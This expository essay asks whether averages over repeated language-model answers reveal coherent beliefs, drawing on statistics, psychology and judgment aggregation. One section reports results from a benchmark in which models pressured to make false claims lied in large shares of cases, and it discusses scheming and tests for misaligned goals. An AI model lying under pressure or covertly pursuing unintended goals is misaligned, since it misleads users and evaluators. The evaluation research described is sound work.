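# Whether averages over many language model answers reveal coherent beliefs

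## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give different answers when someone asks them the same question more than once. Suppose a researcher asks a model the same yes-or-no question 100 times and gets 70 answers of "yes" and 30 of "no". The 70% figure comes from counting the answers, and no single answer contains it. It is not obvious whether that figure measures a belief the model holds, namely 70% confidence that the answer is yes, or whether counting the answers only makes the model appear to have one.

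Some researchers treat how often a model repeats an answer as a sign of its confidence. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and measured how often each of several OpenAI models gave its most frequent answer when asked the same question 100 times. They wrote that a higher frequency "typically indicates that the model is more confident in its answers". Knowing why the answers vary helps in judging that interpretation.

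### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it draws a marker that ends the answer. A sample is one output that a model generates this way from a given prompt, independently of its other outputs.

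Temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every logit by the temperature, τ, before it applies softmax, so τ = 1 changes nothing. Lower values favour the most likely tokens, and higher values flatten the distribution. In the textbook's example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at τ = 1 to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 10, the four words are almost equally likely.

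If the answer in the opening case is a single token, the effect of temperature is easy to calculate. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens, so dividing the logits by τ raises the odds to the power 1/τ. Odds of 7 to 3 at temperature 1 become 49 to 9 at temperature 0.5, so "yes" comes up 84% of the time. At temperature 2 the share is 60%, and at 0.1 it is above 99.9%. The weights (the numbers inside the model that training fixed) and the prompt stay the same throughout, so if the count were the model's confidence, an experimenter could raise that confidence just by lowering the temperature. Temperature 1 is special because the count there estimates the probabilities that the model itself computed, but a probability of writing "yes" is not by itself a degree of belief that yes is true.

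Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, which complicates things further. The chance of "yes" is then an average over all the reasoning texts r that the model might write:

P(yes | prompt) = Σ P(r | prompt) × P(yes | prompt, r)

A total probability of 70% for "yes" can arise because every reasoning text leaves "yes" at 70%, or because seven texts in ten make "yes" almost certain and the other three make "no" almost certain. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) sampled five reasoning texts for each case, then drew several probability estimates from each text. In the two models they tested, the choice of reasoning text accounted for about half of the variation in the estimates.

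Experimenters cannot always remove these influences. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 can fail if it sets a temperature, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that users cannot turn off that model's reasoning. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user quotes an error message according to which a GPT-5 model accepts only a temperature of 1. How often such a system gives a particular answer therefore depends on the vendor's settings and on variation in the reasoning text, as well as on the model's weights.

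Separate samples share only the weights and the prompt. Anthropic's *Messages examples* describes the company's interface as stateless, meaning that the user's program must send the whole conversation with every request, and Jurafsky and Martin note that prompting doesn't change the weights. So the fortieth answer cannot take account of the previous thirty-nine. A person asked the same question 100 times would remember, and would probably stick to the first answer out of consistency or boredom. The 100 samples are closer to 100 identical copies of a person, each asked once. This is why Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model, meaning the weights, from an instance, meaning the weights together with the particular text now in the context. Even if the 70% figure is somebody's confidence, it could belong to the model and to none of its instances. Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy"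 for the mistake of assuming that a group figure applies to the group's members.

### Numbers computed over many samples

An aggregate statistic is any number computed over many samples. The share of "yes" answers, 0.70 in the opening case, is an answer frequency. Suppose each sample also states a probability of "yes", which is 80% in the 70 samples that answer "yes" and 20% in the 30 that answer "no". The mean of the stated probabilities is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. A majority vote returns "yes" and discards the 30 "no" answers. The same 100 outputs therefore give three different results, and someone might report any of them as what the model thinks.

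Other measures give different figures. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) takes a majority vote over repeated answers to medical questions and computes confidence from their entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread over the options. Complete agreement scores 1, while a 70 to 30 split scores 0.44 when a third option, reserved for unusable responses, receives no answers. The study treats this score as a measure of answer stability, which is a much weaker claim than saying the model has a belief.

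For preferences, the aggregate statistic is a fitted utility function. Researchers give a model many forced choices, which are questions with two outcomes and no neutral answer, and count how often it picks each outcome. They then look for a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes, that reproduces the counts. Under a common logistic rule, if a model picks outcome A over outcome B in 70 of 100 samples, A's utility is about 0.85 higher than B's, since ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fitted utilities of this kind over 530 outcomes. They excluded the models whose fitted function was less than 80% accurate, on the ground that a utility function did not describe those models' preferences well.

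### Credence, coherence and calibration

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow would, other things being equal, pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains. A credence is held by a believer, so it differs from an answer frequency, which is a property of a set of outputs.

Credences are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain is incoherent. They would pay $1.20 for two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't, and so lose 20 cents whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that stated probabilities allow one if and only if they are incoherent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies this theorem to language models,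 which lets a tester check their coherence without knowing which events happened.

Models can fail such tests badly. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave their confidence in each of four mutually exclusive options, and the four figures should have summed to 100%. When the answer being rated was the model's own, the average totals ran from roughly 198% to 315%. The count in the opening case passes the same test automatically, because the shares of yes and no in any 100 answers sum to 100%. For preferences, coherence means fitting a single ordering, so it is incoherent to prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea.

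*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes calibration as agreement between the probability assigned to outcomes and the frequency with which they occur. When a calibrated model gives answers with 75% confidence, 75% of them are right. Calibration is a property of answers to many questions, so a single split of 70 to 30 is neither calibrated nor uncalibrated. Coherence doesn't guarantee calibration. If a forecaster in a desert announces a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of a dry day every morning, the probabilities are coherent, but it almost never rains.

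The choice of statistic matters here too. When Wei and colleagues measured confidence by answer frequency, the figures for OpenAI's o1-preview roughly matched its accuracy. When they asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, every model overstated it. Both measures are called confidence, but they cannot both equal the model's credence. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) argues more generally that different signals of confidence capture different aspects of it and need not measure one underlying belief.

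### The argument from averages to beliefs

The inference from a tidy average to a believing model has three steps:

1. The aggregate statistic has the form that a coherent believer's answers would have.
2. A coherent believer is the best explanation of that form.
3. So the model has coherent beliefs or goals.

Researchers can check premise 1 by measurement, and it holds for some models and some statistics. The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which is open to doubt because the same form can have more than one cause. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, rather than as the holder of a single coherent view. In this account, the 70 "yes" answers come from views on which the answer is yes, the 30 "no" answers come from views on which it is no, and none of the views contains a credence of 0.7. A single believer who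 answers "yes" 70% of the time would produce the same count. Asking the question another thousand times would give a more precise estimate of the split but would not help distinguish the two explanations.

A defender of premise 2 therefore needs evidence that would distinguish a believer from its rivals. Smolin and Wilder offer some. They collected 16 kinds of answer from each model on the same cases, including stated probabilities, decisions and bets. From some of the answers they inferred one number per case and used it to predict the remaining answers. This number is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that would explain many observed answers at once. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Counting alone cannot easily explain why a number inferred from stated probabilities should predict how a model bets. But Smolin and Wilder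 concede that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that it is evidence of belief.

Agreement between samples is weaker evidence of belief than it looks, because a fixed habit of producing one string of words would lead to the same agreement. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined wrong answers from two models and generated three further samples for each. All three repeated the mistake in four of nine cases for DeepSeek and two of eight for Sonnet. These results count against treating agreement as a sign of truth, but not against belief, since a believer can be consistently wrong.

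The opposite argument is that when a model's samples scatter, or its stated probabilities break the axioms of probability, the best explanation is that the model has no beliefs. Freedman and Toni (2025) come close to this argument in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*. They tested models on claims whose truth is indeterminate and concluded that the models could not provide rational and coherent representations of probabilistic beliefs. This finding is about what the models can express, and concluding that they have no beliefs would take a further step.

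The further step is as shaky as premise 2. Sampling at temperature 1 makes answers vary by design, whatever the weights encode. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), incoherent reports mean either that the underlying beliefs violate the axioms or that the measurement fails to capture them faithfully. People contradict themselves too, as Smolin and Wilder point out, and hardly anyone infers that people believe nothing. It seems better to treat coherence as a matter of degree. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) does so with probabilities estimated from models' internal representations. It found little exact coherence, but the estimates generally needed only modest adjustments to become coherent. How much incoherence is compatible with having beliefs depends on what holding a belief requires, and philosophers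 disagree about that.

### Why the answer matters for safety tests

Lying means saying what one believes to be false, so a test for lying has to measure belief as well as statements. Ren and colleagues built the MASK test on this definition. In each of 1,500 examples, they pressured a model to make a false claim, then asked about the same fact neutrally three times, adding two related questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a contrary claim under pressure counts as a lie. When they conflict, Ren and colleagues say the model has "no belief" and so cannot have lied. By this measure, GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of the examples and Grok 2 in 63%.

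The rule works well where a model almost always gives the same answer, but when its answers split 70 to 30 between "yes" and "no", the result depends on chance. Three independent samples all agree with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37. Based on the repeated question alone, the rule would therefore assign the model a belief in roughly one run out of three, and in nearly 3% of runs that belief would be "no". The same false claim could count as a lie in one run and not in another, even with the same weights and prompts.

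Tests for misaligned goals face the same difficulty. Scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, is defined in terms of beliefs and intentions. Ren and colleagues found that models whose fitted utilities ranked honest acts further above dishonest ones lied less often. The correlation weakened to about −0.52 when they included the examples on which a model had no consistent belief. Evaluators could look for dangerous goals by fitting utilities before a model's release, if a fitted utility describes a goal. But if it only summarises a batch of forced choices, a reassuring score is weak evidence of what the model will do when it isn't asked to choose between two options.

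Some proposals for safe AI go further and build the system out of probability judgments, which must be calibrated and combine properly. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether the judgments of seven leading models obey the law of total probability. This law requires the overall probability of an event to equal the average of its probabilities under each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between the models, and models were more likely to be wrong where they were persistently incoherent.

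## When a group average misdescribes its members

Decades before anyone sampled a language model, sociologists and psychologists had found that a group statistic can misdescribe the group's members. One of their disputes, over whether people predict everyday quantities in a Bayesian way, closely resembles the dispute over models. Both concern whether an average accurately describes the individual answers behind it.

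### Literacy and foreign birth

Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), demonstrated the ecological fallacy with the 1930 United States census. He measured the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy, a number between −1 and +1 that is positive when two traits tend to occur together. Among people aged ten and over, it was +0.118. About 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of natives. Robinson then correlated each state's percentage of foreign-born residents with its percentage of illiterates and got −0.526. Using nine large regions instead of states gave −0.619. A reader who took the state correlation to describe individuals would wrongly conclude that immigrants were more literate than natives.

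The signs differ because immigrants tended to settle in states where natives were unusually literate, so comparing states mostly measures differences between their native populations. R-bloggers' *Open data and ecological fallacy* reprints some of the data. In New Mexico, 3% of the population was foreign-born and 7.7% was illiterate, while in Washington 19% was foreign-born and 0.8% was illiterate. Immigrants in Washington were about ten times as likely to be illiterate as natives there (2.9% against 0.3%), but so few natives were illiterate that the state's overall rate was still far below New Mexico's.

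Percentages for a state don't determine what is true of its residents. Suppose a state has 100 inhabitants, of whom 20 are foreign-born and 10 are illiterate. If all ten illiterates are immigrants, the correlation among persons is +0.67. If none of them are, it is −0.17. The state reports the same two percentages in both cases. Robinson gave the exact relation between the correlations, which can be rearranged as:

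r = η₁η₂ × r(between areas) + √(1 − η₁²) √(1 − η₂²) × r(within areas)

Here r is the correlation among persons, and η₁ and η₂ measure how strongly each trait clusters by area, from 0 to 1. When the clustering is slight, the first product is small, so the correlation between areas can be large and still contribute almost nothing to r. In Robinson's data, the discrepancy was greater for larger areas. The correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.203 among persons, 0.773 among states and 0.946 among regions.

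The same pattern can appear in research on language models, with questions in place of states and samples in place of residents. Suppose a researcher asks a model 50 questions, 100 times each, and every sample includes a probability and a bet size. Across questions, the average probability might correlate almost perfectly with the average bet, because some questions are easier than others. But within any one question, the samples with higher probabilities might have no larger bets than the rest.

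### Learning curves that no learner has

Averaging can also change the apparent shape of a process. Psychologists often plot learning by averaging many learners' scores at each stage of training, and the curve usually climbs smoothly. In 1956 the psychologist William Estes warned against treating such a curve as a description of an individual learner. As *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* summarises his argument, an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same mean curve, so averaged data generally cannot show the form of individual learning.

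Suppose ten people learn to sort pictures into two categories. Each of them guesses, scoring 50%, until they discover the rule, and scores 100% from then on. They make the discovery at different times:

| Learners | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three people | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two people | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
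| One person | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Mean of all ten | 50% | 70% | 85% | 95% | 100% |

The mean rises in shrinking steps, but no learner in the table improves this way or ever scores 70% or 85%. Ten gradual learners who each scored 50%, 70%, 85%, 95% and 100% would produce the same mean. A researcher who saw only the bottom row could not tell the two groups apart, but could do so from any single learner's scores.

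Real learners show a similar discrepancy. Psychologists had long described learning with one smooth power law, in which gains diminish steadily with practice. In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) analysed 25,280 individual curves of 500 measurements each. They found that several power laws joined end to end described individuals better, with a brief drop in performance at each transition.

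An average can even follow a different mathematical law from every individual in it. Suppose each person forgets exponentially, retaining a fraction e^(−λt) of what they learned after time t, and the rate λ varies between people according to an exponential distribution with mean 1. The average retention is then

∫ e^(−λ) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + t), with λ running from 0 to infinity,

which is a power function, although nobody in the group forgets by a power function. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* describes a matching result for learning by Heathcote and colleagues, who analysed 40 data sets covering 475 people. An exponential curve described more than 80% of the individual cases better, but averaging biased the results towards a power function. If averaging can produce a power law that no member follows, a Bayesian pattern in an average might have the same origin.

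### When group results do transfer

The psychologist Peter Molenaar argued that results for a group apply to its members only when the process that generates the data is ergodic. In an ergodic process, averaging over many people at one time gives the same result as averaging over one person at many times. This requires every member to follow the same statistical process, and that process to stay the same over time. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* makes the same point about medical studies. People with mood disorders have higher levels of the hormone cortisol on average, but a study that followed 30 people separately found that the link between mood and cortisol differed greatly from one person to the next.

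Two imaginary groups of 100 people show how a group average can misdescribe its members. In the first group, each person answers a question afresh every day, with a 70% chance of saying "yes". In the second, 70 people always say "yes" and 30 always say "no". On any day, about 70% of each group says "yes". Over 100 days, each person in the first group says "yes" about 70 times, which matches the group average. Each person in the second group says "yes" either 100 times or never, so the average describes none of them.

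Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) measured how much group statistics can differ from those of individuals. According to *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, in six samples they found that variance was up to four times larger in individuals than in groups. When they compared people with one another, fear and avoidance always went together. When they looked at the same people over time, one subgroup showed no such link, and a small share of individuals were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it.

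In *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data About the Pervasiveness*, Speelman and McGann (2020) conclude that human data generally do not justify applying sample statistics to individuals. They propose examining how many individuals show an effect. Researchers could do the same with a language model by reporting how many sampled answers show a pattern, as well as whether the average shows it.

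### Everyday predictions that look Bayesian

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates to predict totals from partial information, such as how much a film will earn altogether if it has earned $10 million so far, or how long a man will live if he is now 18. Each student made one prediction on each of five topics, based on one of five possible starting figures.

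Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared the answers with those of an ideal Bayesian, who starts with a prior (credences held before the evidence) and revises it in proportion to how well each hypothesis predicted what was then observed. For a total T and an observed figure t:

P(T | t) ∝ P(t | T) × P(T)

The left side is the posterior, the credence in each total after learning t. P(T) is the prior, here the actual distribution of totals. P(t | T) is the likelihood, the probability of encountering t if the total is T. They assumed that one is equally likely to meet a man at any point in his life, so the likelihood is 1/T for totals at or above t and zero for totals below it. The Bayesian prediction is the median of the posterior, which the true total is equally likely to fall above or below.

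The right prediction rule depends on the prior. Film takings follow a power law, in which most films earn modest amounts and a few earn fortunes. If T is a film's total takings and t is its takings so far, the prior P(T) is proportional to T^(−γ). Multiplying this prior by the likelihood and adding up the probability above x gives P(T > x | t) = (t/x)^γ. Setting that to one half gives the median, x = 2^(1/γ) × t. The Bayesian prediction is therefore the takings so far multiplied by a constant, which is about 1.5 for real films, so a film that has taken $40 million is predicted to take $60 million in total. The same rule would be absurd for life spans, since it implies that a man of 75 will live to 112. Life spans follow a bell curve with a mean of about 75 years and a standard deviation of about 16. The Bayesian prediction is roughly the mean for a young man and a little more than his current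 age for an old man. For the reigns of pharaohs, the right rule is to add a constant of about six and a half years.

The students' median predictions followed these different rules. On five topics (life spans, film takings, film running times, the lengths of poems and terms in the US House of Representatives) they were indistinguishable from the Bayesian predictions, although Griffiths and Tenenbaum had not tuned the model to the answers. The medians for cake baking times were also close. Predictions for pharaohs' reigns had the right form but were too high, apparently because people overestimate the typical reign. The eighth topic, time spent waiting on the telephone, was not an independent test, because Griffiths and Tenenbaum did not know the true distribution and inferred a prior from the answers.

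They concluded that people know accurately how such quantities are distributed and use that knowledge nearly optimally. But each student had answered only one question on each topic, and each median combined the answers of roughly 25 to 40 students. The medians showed the Bayesian pattern, while no single student had given enough answers to show it.

### A crowd with two memories each

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) proposed that the knowledge might come from the crowd. In their model, MinK, each person remembers only k examples of a quantity, such as the ages at which two relatives died. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, describe how a person in this model answers:

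1. Recall k instances, which are random draws from the true distribution. Mozer and colleagues favoured k = 2.
2. Discard any instance smaller than the figure in the question.
3. Answer with the smallest instance that remains.
4. If none remains, guess a fixed proportion above the figure in the question, (1 + g) × t.

Suppose five people with different memories predict the life span of a man who is now 61, and g is 0.1. The first remembers deaths at 58 and 79, discards the 58, and answers 79. The second remembers deaths at 72 and 88 and answers 72. The third remembers deaths at 74 and 84 and answers 74. The fourth remembers deaths at 81 and 90 and answers 81. The fifth remembers only deaths at 49 and 55, discards both, and guesses 67. The median answer is 74.

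A very large crowd of such people, with memories drawn from the bell curve for life spans, would also have a median prediction of about 74, while the ideal Bayesian would predict about 77 for the same man. Nobody in the crowd knows the mean or the spread of human life spans, and someone whose two memories are of early deaths will predict badly. The median is still within a few years of the Bayesian answer because the crowd's memories together cover the distribution.

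Across the eight topics that Griffiths and Tenenbaum had analysed, the two-instance model reproduced the median predictions more precisely than the Bayesian model did. However, using one value of g for every topic gave a very poor fit for life spans, so Mozer and colleagues recommended a different value there. Lewandowsky and colleagues object that to know how far above the current figure to guess for each topic, a person needs some of the knowledge of distributions that the model was supposed to do without.

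Mozer and colleagues also argued from the variability of the answers. If every student had the same accurate prior and reported the median of the posterior, students who saw the same figure would all give the same answer. Their answers varied, as they would if students relied on different pairs of memories. This is a good objection to the view that people are identical Bayesians who each report a best guess, but a weaker one to the view that they each draw an answer at random from the posterior, since those answers would also differ. No one could tell from the medians which kind of person had produced them, and neither Griffiths and Tenenbaum nor Mozer and colleagues had tested individuals repeatedly.

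### Asking the same people again

The two-instance model's predictions for a person depend on which two instances that person remembers, which an experimenter doesn't know, so giving each person many questions would not have been enough. Lewandowsky and colleagues therefore used iterated learning, a procedure in which a person's answer to one question is used to generate the next. If someone predicts that a 39-year-old man will live to 80, the computer picks a random number between 0 and 80, say 52, and later asks about a man of that age. The new answer sets the range for the question after that.

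For a Bayesian who draws each answer from the posterior, the answers eventually follow the prior itself. Write h for an answer and d for the figure shown in a question. If the current answers follow the prior P(h), the next figures occur with probability

Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(d), summing over h,

and the next answers h′ occur with probability

Σ P(h′ | d) P(d) = P(h′), summing over d.

Once the answers follow the prior, they keep following it. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that, under mild conditions, a chain of this kind reaches the prior from any starting point.

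Someone with two fixed memories gets stuck on one answer instead. A person who remembers deaths at 70 and 89, and is first asked about a man of 83, discards 70 and answers 89. If the next age is 52, the person answers 70. From then on the computer can only pick ages up to 70, so the answer is always 70. Lewandowsky and colleagues simulated such people and found that after ten rounds, 94% to 100% of them would be giving one constant answer on most topics, and 77% on film takings. Any difference between the hypotheses can affect the answers in every round, so a small difference in one prediction becomes a large one over the chain.

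Thirty-five people in Australia and the United States each completed eight chains of 20 questions, with the chains mixed together. Six chains could be compared with known distributions. The answers settled within a few rounds, whatever the starting figure. Combined across people, the answers matched the Bayesian predictions more closely than the two-instance predictions on four topics: film takings, reigns of pharaohs, film running times and baking times. The two-instance model did slightly better on poems and life spans.

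These comparisons also combined many people's answers, so individual results are more telling. For each person, Lewandowsky and colleagues measured how steeply the last ten answers on a topic rose with the figure in the question. The two-instance model implies a slope of zero once a person is stuck. The average slope was 0.86 for film takings, and only one of the 35 people had a slope of zero or below. For pharaohs, the average was 0.82, and three people had slopes of zero or below. Slopes were much smaller for film running times, where 16 of the 35 were at or below zero, but a Bayesian's answers would also be nearly flat there for most questions. On the topics where the two hypotheses made clearly different predictions, most people's answers fit the Bayesian one.

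The result rules out people who rely on a small, fixed set of memories, but not people who have a large store of memories and retrieve only a few for each answer. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that if such people gave suitable weight to what they retrieved, this experiment could not distinguish them from full Bayesians. They also concede that they could not observe the prior or the way of answering separately, because they inferred both from the same answers. They did establish that each person has access to more than two examples and behaves as though drawing from a distribution, which more medians of the original kind could not have shown.

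### From people to samples

In experiments on language models, samples correspond to the students, and an answer frequency or a mean corresponds to the median. On a two-instance account of a model, the reasoning text in each sample would raise one or two considerations, the answer would follow from those alone, and only the average over many samples would weigh the considerations as a Bayesian would. Such a model could look Bayesian on average even if none of its samples updated correctly.

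The main difference is that the students had different memories, whereas all the samples come from one set of weights. If 100 samples use the same prompt and settings, each has the same probability of answering "yes" before it begins. They resemble the imaginary group whose members answer afresh, with no faction bound to say "yes" from the start. An answer frequency therefore describes a single system, unlike a median over students, so researchers have a stronger basis for attributing what the average shows to the model.

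The average doesn't necessarily describe any single instance. If the reasoning text each instance writes settles its answer, the instances resemble the divided group, and the 70% figure is true of none of them. Instances that are statistically identical before they start can be very different by the time they answer.

Sharing the weights also affects which version of a two-instance account is plausible. A student who knows of only two deaths has no other ages to recall, but every sample can draw on all of the model's stored knowledge. Lewandowsky and colleagues left open a version in which each answer uses a little of a large store, and this fits a language model much better than the version they refuted. Under this version, the model could represent a distribution well even though any one answer reflects only a fragment of it.

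The closest counterpart to retesting a student would be to keep questioning one instance within the same conversation. The match is imperfect because the instance's earlier answers remain in its context and may influence the later ones, so consistency could come from copying. Lewandowsky and colleagues mixed the questions from eight chains into one sequence. A researcher could do the same with a model, but the earlier answers would still be in its context.

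### Iterated learning with language models

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied the procedure to OpenAI's GPT-4, running 100 chains of 12 steps at temperature 1. In the life-span task, GPT-4 received a man's age and predicted how long he would live. A program then picked a new age between 1 and that prediction for the next prompt. The tasks covered the same six everyday quantities that had given usable results with people, as well as coin flips and causes and effects.

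For all six quantities, the most common answers in GPT-4's final distributions matched those of the human participants. For pharaohs, GPT-4's predictions were more accurate than people's. Zhu and Griffiths also tried questions with no settled answer, and the chains gave a median date of 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

For the causal tasks, the researchers checked whether the priors recovered from the chains helped to predict separate judgments that GPT-4 made about new data. This test is more demanding than checking whether the priors resemble human distributions, because a prior should also affect judgments outside the procedure that revealed it. For causes that produce an effect, predictions based on the recovered prior correlated with the judgments at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior, which treats every causal strength as equally likely. For causes that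 prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, although the uniform prior's errors were typically slightly smaller. The recovered priors therefore had some predictive value, but mostly not much more than the uniform prior.

As Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge, the method assumes that the model behaves roughly as a Bayesian and draws its answers from a posterior. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a proof that repeated self-training amplifies a model's prior biases. The proof likewise assumes that learning from a prompt approximates Bayesian inference. This is a substantial assumption, because language models often give incoherent probability judgments. If it fails, the chains may still settle into a stable distribution, but that distribution need not be a prior.

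Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed how this can happen. In the coin task, a model sees the result of ten flips and predicts the number of heads in the next 100. Its prediction sets the bias of the coin for ten new flips, and the steps repeat to form a chain. GPT-4's chains had ended mostly at all heads or all tails. Interpreted as a prior, this would mean that GPT-4 expects coins to always land on the same side. Cui and Yu offered a simpler explanation, that a model might just scale up what it sees, so that three heads in ten becomes a prediction of 30 in 100. Chance then moves the number of heads up or down at each step until it reaches zero or ten, where it stays. Because the expected number never changes, chains that start at three heads end at all heads 30% of the time and at all tails 70% of the time. The procedure would therefore produce the two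 peaks even though such a model has no opinion about coins.

Starting chains from different values can help distinguish the two explanations. A chain that draws from a posterior should end in the same distribution wherever it starts, while the endpoint of a chain that merely scales up depends on the start. The endpoints for the smaller model GPT-4o mini depended on the start, as expected from scaling. Chains from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku ended in the same distribution from every start, with its peak near a fair coin. GPT-4o's chains also ended in the same place every time, but at all heads. Cui and Yu attribute this to the model avoiding predictions of zero heads, which meant chains could get stuck only at all heads, and they do not treat it as a belief about coins. Ending in the same place from every start is therefore not enough to show that a chain has revealed a prior.

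In the life-span task, the chains of every model that Cui and Yu tested converged to similar distributions from different starts. This counts against simple scaling but does not exclude the two-instance account. A person with two fixed memories also reaches the same answer from any start, and Lewandowsky and colleagues could detect such a person only because the person used the same two memories at every step. If each step of a model's chain is a fresh sample, the model could draw on two new considerations every time and never get stuck on a constant answer. Constant answers were the sign of limited knowledge that decided the dispute about people, and they would then be missing even if each of the model's answers rested on very little. To look for them, an experimenter would have to run the whole chain within one instance and compare its answers with those of chains built from fresh samples.

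## What averaging does to coherent and incoherent answers

Simple arithmetic shows that an aggregate statistic can look coherent even when every sample is incoherent, and that majority voting can turn samples that are each consistent into a contradiction. The argument from averages to beliefs starts with an aggregate statistic that looks coherent.

### Opposite errors cancel

Suppose each of 100 samples states two probabilities, one that it will rain tomorrow and one that it won't:

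| | Rain | No rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 samples | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 50 samples | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Mean of all 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Anyone who bet according to either sample alone would be certain to lose 20 cents. The first sample is the incoherent pair from the earlier betting example. Someone using the second would sell the same two tickets for 80 cents and then owe a dollar. But nobody could make a Dutch book against someone who bet according to the means.

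A researcher could detect the problem by adding up the two probabilities within each sample before averaging. This isn't possible in many experiments, because researchers ask for each probability in a separate prompt to keep one answer from influencing another. Each sample then contains only one of the two probabilities, so any incoherence is between samples and is a property of the model rather than of an instance.

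### Coherent samples usually have coherent means

If the two probabilities sum to 1 in every one of n samples, their means must also sum to 1:

mean P(A) + mean P(not A) = (1/n) Σ [pᵢ(A) + pᵢ(not A)]
= (1/n) × n = 1

The same reasoning applies to the axiom that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. In mathematical terms, the set of coherent credences is convex, meaning that any weighted average of its members is also a member. So if every sample states all the relevant probabilities and the means are incoherent, at least one sample must be incoherent. But the means can be coherent even if no sample is.

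The guarantee fails when samples also state conditional probabilities and a researcher averages each figure separately. Suppose the samples estimate whether a pump has a worn bearing and whether it will fail:

| | Worn | Fails if worn | Fails if not worn | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the samples | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| The other half | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.46 |

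Each sample obeys the law of total probability (in the first row, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74), but the means do not. Combining the means gives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40, while the mean of the samples' totals is 0.46. The two differ because the samples that rate a worn bearing as more likely also rate it as more dangerous, and multiplying the separate means leaves out this correlation.

### Majority votes can contradict themselves

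*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) describes a court of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant breached it (q).

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
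| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

If each judge is replaced with 33 language model samples that give the same answers, the frequencies of "yes" are 67%, 67% and 33%, which one person could coherently hold as credences. This follows from the proof about means, because a consistent set of yes-or-no answers is a coherent set of credences of 1 and 0, and an answer frequency is the mean of those credences. The contradiction appears only when the majority vote rounds 67% up to "yes" and 33% down to "no". Contradictory majority answers are therefore not evidence that any sample contradicts itself.

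Other ways of voting avoid the contradiction but give conflicting verdicts. The defendant is liable if the researcher takes votes only on p and on q and deduces the rest, but not if the researcher takes a vote only on "p and q". List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can accept every possible combination of consistent judgments, give all individuals equal weight, treat every proposition by the same rule and always produce a complete and consistent result. Their theorem covers only yes-or-no judgments, so it does not apply to averages of credences.

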